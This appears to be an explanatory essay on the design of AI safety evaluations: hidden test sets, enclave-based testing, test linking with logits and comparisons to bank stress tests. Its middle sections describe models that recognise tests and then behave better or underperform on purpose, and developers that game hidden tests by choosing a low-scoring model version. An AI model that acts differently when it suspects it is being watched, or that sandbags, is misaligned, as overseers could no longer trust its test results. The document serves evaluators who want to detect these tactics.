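Barr (2026) argued in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* that the Fed's freeze on capital buffers was evidence that its stress tests were already stagnating. One delay during a changeover is weak evidence of a lasting problem, though OFHEO's experience makes his concern plausible. The Fed now plans to seek comments every year, whereas OFHEO never updated its default model.

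From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's two most recent results. It expects the changes as a whole to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements. Averaging alone could do this. If yearly results vary independently around a steady level with standard deviation *s*, the change from one year to the next has a standard deviation of √2*s*. Consecutive two-year averages share one year's result, which cancels out, so the standard deviation of the change falls to √2*s*/2.

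But averaging also shows only half of a lasting deterioration in the first year. It would therefore be a poor choice for AI models, whose abilities can grow a lot from one release to the next.

Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, would stop using the test to set capital requirements. According to 鲍, he wants supervisors to use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks would then have less reason to game the test, but a bad result would also have less effect.

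### Withholding the test data

If an AI regulator publishes the attacker's resources, the type of target and the scoring rule but withholds the tasks, outsiders can debate how severe the test is without seeing the answers.

In July 2026, NIST began the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme for testing models on unseen data. Data providers contribute an original dataset that others cannot access and a task to perform on it, while model providers submit models (NIST, 2026). NIST scores all the models on the same data with the same measures. A public leaderboard will show each eligible model's name, scores and uncertainty.

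The programme started with three tests and results from one model, but NIST wants to eventually cover hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains. The first tasks involve images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, so the programme does not yet test dangerous capabilities. Participation is voluntary. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that isn't secret. NIST also warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

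A developer can learn something about a hidden test from its models' scores, even if the questions never leak. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a developer submits 20 versions of a model that would each answer half of all such questions correctly. If the versions' errors are independent, the lowest score will be about 41 percent and the highest about 59 percent by chance. A developer that wanted to look safe could release the version that scored 41 percent. The organiser can prevent this by limiting the number of submissions or by using fresh questions for the final test.

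An organiser can also detect whether a developer has prepared a model for the test by publishing half of the tasks and withholding an equally difficult half. If a model completes 5 of 100 published tasks but 50 of 100 withheld ones, the developer has probably trained it to refuse or fail the published tasks. Differences in difficulty could explain a small gap, so the organiser should first check that models that predate the test score about the same on both halves.

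Outsiders also need some assurance that the organiser did not change a secret test after seeing the results. The organiser can publish a cryptographic hash of the test beforehand, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is edited. When the organiser retires the test, it publishes the whole file, and anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. However, outsiders cannot look for errors in the test until then, and the organiser can never publish tasks that would help an attacker.

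### Hiding the model and the test from each other

Evaluators can keep their questions from a developer by running the model on their own computers, but the developer then has to give them the model's weights. In March 2026, the American testing centre began working with the non-profit OpenMined on evaluation methods that keep data confidential, ExecutiveGov reports.

One such method uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot read. The developer and the evaluator agree on the program that will run the test. The enclave then produces a signed message proving that it is running that program. Each side encrypts its material so that only the enclave can decrypt it, and sends it in. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results, so neither side sees the other's material.

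Both sides still have to trust the company that made the processor and check that the program does not leak more than it should. The method suits a list of questions better than a long cyber range with many machines and tools. It also makes cheating harder to detect. AISI's staff read transcripts to detect cheating, but a transcript could reveal details of the model to the evaluator or of the test to the developer. An independent reader could see the transcripts instead, but both sides would have to trust that reader too.

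### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model with this ability may behave better during tests, or deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means that given one random test and one random piece of real use, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both people and models spotted tests more easily when the AI in them acted as an agent.

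Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, measured how often the model wrote that it suspected a test. The model did so in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated audit, and may have had suspicions in others without writing them down. When researchers suppressed internal signals linked to recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, so recognising tests was probably affecting the model's behaviour. Both studies predate the leading models of 2026, which may recognise tests more easily.

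Two equally dangerous models can get different test results if one is better at detecting tests. Suppose each model gives dangerous help in half of the conversations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. Each misclassifies 20 percent of real conversations as tests, so each gives dangerous help in 40 percent of real conversations. The first model detects 80 percent of tests, so it gives dangerous help in only 10 percent of them. The second detects 30 percent of tests and gives dangerous help in 35 percent. Comparing only the test results would wrongly suggest that the first model was much safer.

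A model can recognise that it is being tested even if the test has been kept secret. Clues may include invented company names, unusually tidy files or an obvious temptation to misbehave, and a new secret test by the same team will often contain the same ones. Containing the model by cutting off its internet access can also be a clue, since a real attacker's computer would normally be online.

Evaluators can make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from records of real work, with private details removed. They can also run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test, and report how much the model's behaviour changes. If the model recognised both versions as tests, unchanged behaviour would not be reassuring. When testing ability, evaluators can counter deliberate underperformance by training the model to do its best on similar tasks, though they may not know whether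 the training has worked completely.

### Linking an old test to a new one

Organisers can replace scenarios regularly so that developers have less time to prepare for each one. But if every scenario is new, nobody can tell whether a change in the results comes from the models or the test. The US Treasury's terrorism exercise has the same problem, because it moved its attack from Newark to Ashburn in 2026. If insurers had also estimated their losses from the Newark attack again that year, the Treasury could have separated changes in their policies from the effect of the new location.

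AI evaluators can keep results comparable when a test changes by running at least one reference model on both the old and new tests. Suppose the model scores 60 percent on the old test and 40 percent on the new one. The simplest way to link the two tests is to use odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The reference model's odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 on the old test and 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67 on the new one.

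The natural logarithm of the odds is called the logit. The linking method assumes that

logit(success rate) = ability of the model − difficulty of the test

The reference model has the same ability on both tests, so any difference between its logits comes from difficulty. Its logit is about 0.41 on the old test and −0.41 on the new one, so the new test is 0.81 logits harder. Another model that scores 50 percent on the new test has a logit of 0 there and would have one of 0.81 on the old test. That means odds of e^0.81, or 2.25, and a success rate of 2.25/3.25, or about 69 percent.

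Simply adding the 20-point difference gives similar answers in the middle of the scale but fails near the top.

| Score on the new test | Old-test score by linking | Old-test score by adding 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 49% | 50% |
| 50% | 69% | 70% |
| 70% | 84% | 90% |
| 90% | 95% | 110% |

The regulator also has to convert its threshold. A threshold of 50 percent on the old test corresponds to about 31 percent on the new one. If the regulator kept the threshold at 50 percent, its rule would become much more lenient without any announced change in policy.

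### When the link fails

The conversion is valid only under several assumptions:

- The reference model is exactly the same version in both tests, with the same harness, budget and scoring rule.
- Both tests measure the same ability.
- The difference in difficulty, in logits, is the same for every model.
- The reference model has not trained on either test, and does not recognise one test more readily than the other and behave differently as a result.

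Evaluators can check the third assumption with a second reference model. If it scores 80 percent on the old test and 70 percent on the new one, the difference is only 0.54 logits, and 50 percent on the new test corresponds to 63 percent on the old one instead of 69. If more runs confirm the disagreement, no single conversion works for every model. Disagreement is likely if the new test adds a skill that some models lack, such as evading active defenders. It can also occur when a test mixes very easy and very hard tasks, because the average score then doesn't follow the formula exactly.

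Training on the old test would also distort the link. Suppose the reference model scored 60 percent on the old test but would have scored 50 percent if it had never seen the questions. Suppose also that the new test is 0.41 logits harder, so a score of 50 percent on it should convert to 60 percent on the old test. The evaluators would instead report 69 percent, exaggerating the ability of the model being tested.

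Chance adds further uncertainty. If the reference model makes *n* independent attempts at each test, with success rates *p* and *q*, the standard error of the difference in logits is approximately

√(1/(*np*(1 − *p*)) + 1/(*nq*(1 − *q*)))

With 50 attempts at each test, the standard error is 0.41, and the 95 percent interval for the converted score runs from about 50 to 83 percent. With 500 attempts, the interval narrows to between 64 and 74 percent. Errors also build up when organisers link each new test only to the one before. After four equally uncertain links, the standard error is twice as large as after one. Organisers can slow this by running an early reference model on every new test, as long as it still succeeds often enough to be informative. This requires access to an archived copy, which is easiest to arrange for a model with public weights.

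Linking works worst when models score near the maximum. Suppose the reference model succeeds in 98 of 100 attempts at the old test and 90 of 100 at the new one. A score of 50 percent on the new test then converts to 84 percent on the old one. If the reference model had succeeded once more on the old test, the converted score would be 92 percent, and if it had succeeded once less, 78 percent. If it had never failed the old test, its logit would be infinite and the conversion would be impossible.

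GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show the same problem when the harness changes instead of the questions. The gap between its scores with the two harnesses ranges from 3.7 to 6.7 logits depending on reasoning effort, partly because nearly all the scores with the better harness are close to 100 percent.

GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, and the two Astra models always did. These models' completion rates can't be used to link Zero Energy to AISI's older range, because neither 0 nor 100 percent has a finite logit. AISI could look for a model of intermediate ability, or compare progress on individual steps that both ranges require. It would be easier to introduce the next range while the best models still fail the current one fairly often, and to run several models on both.
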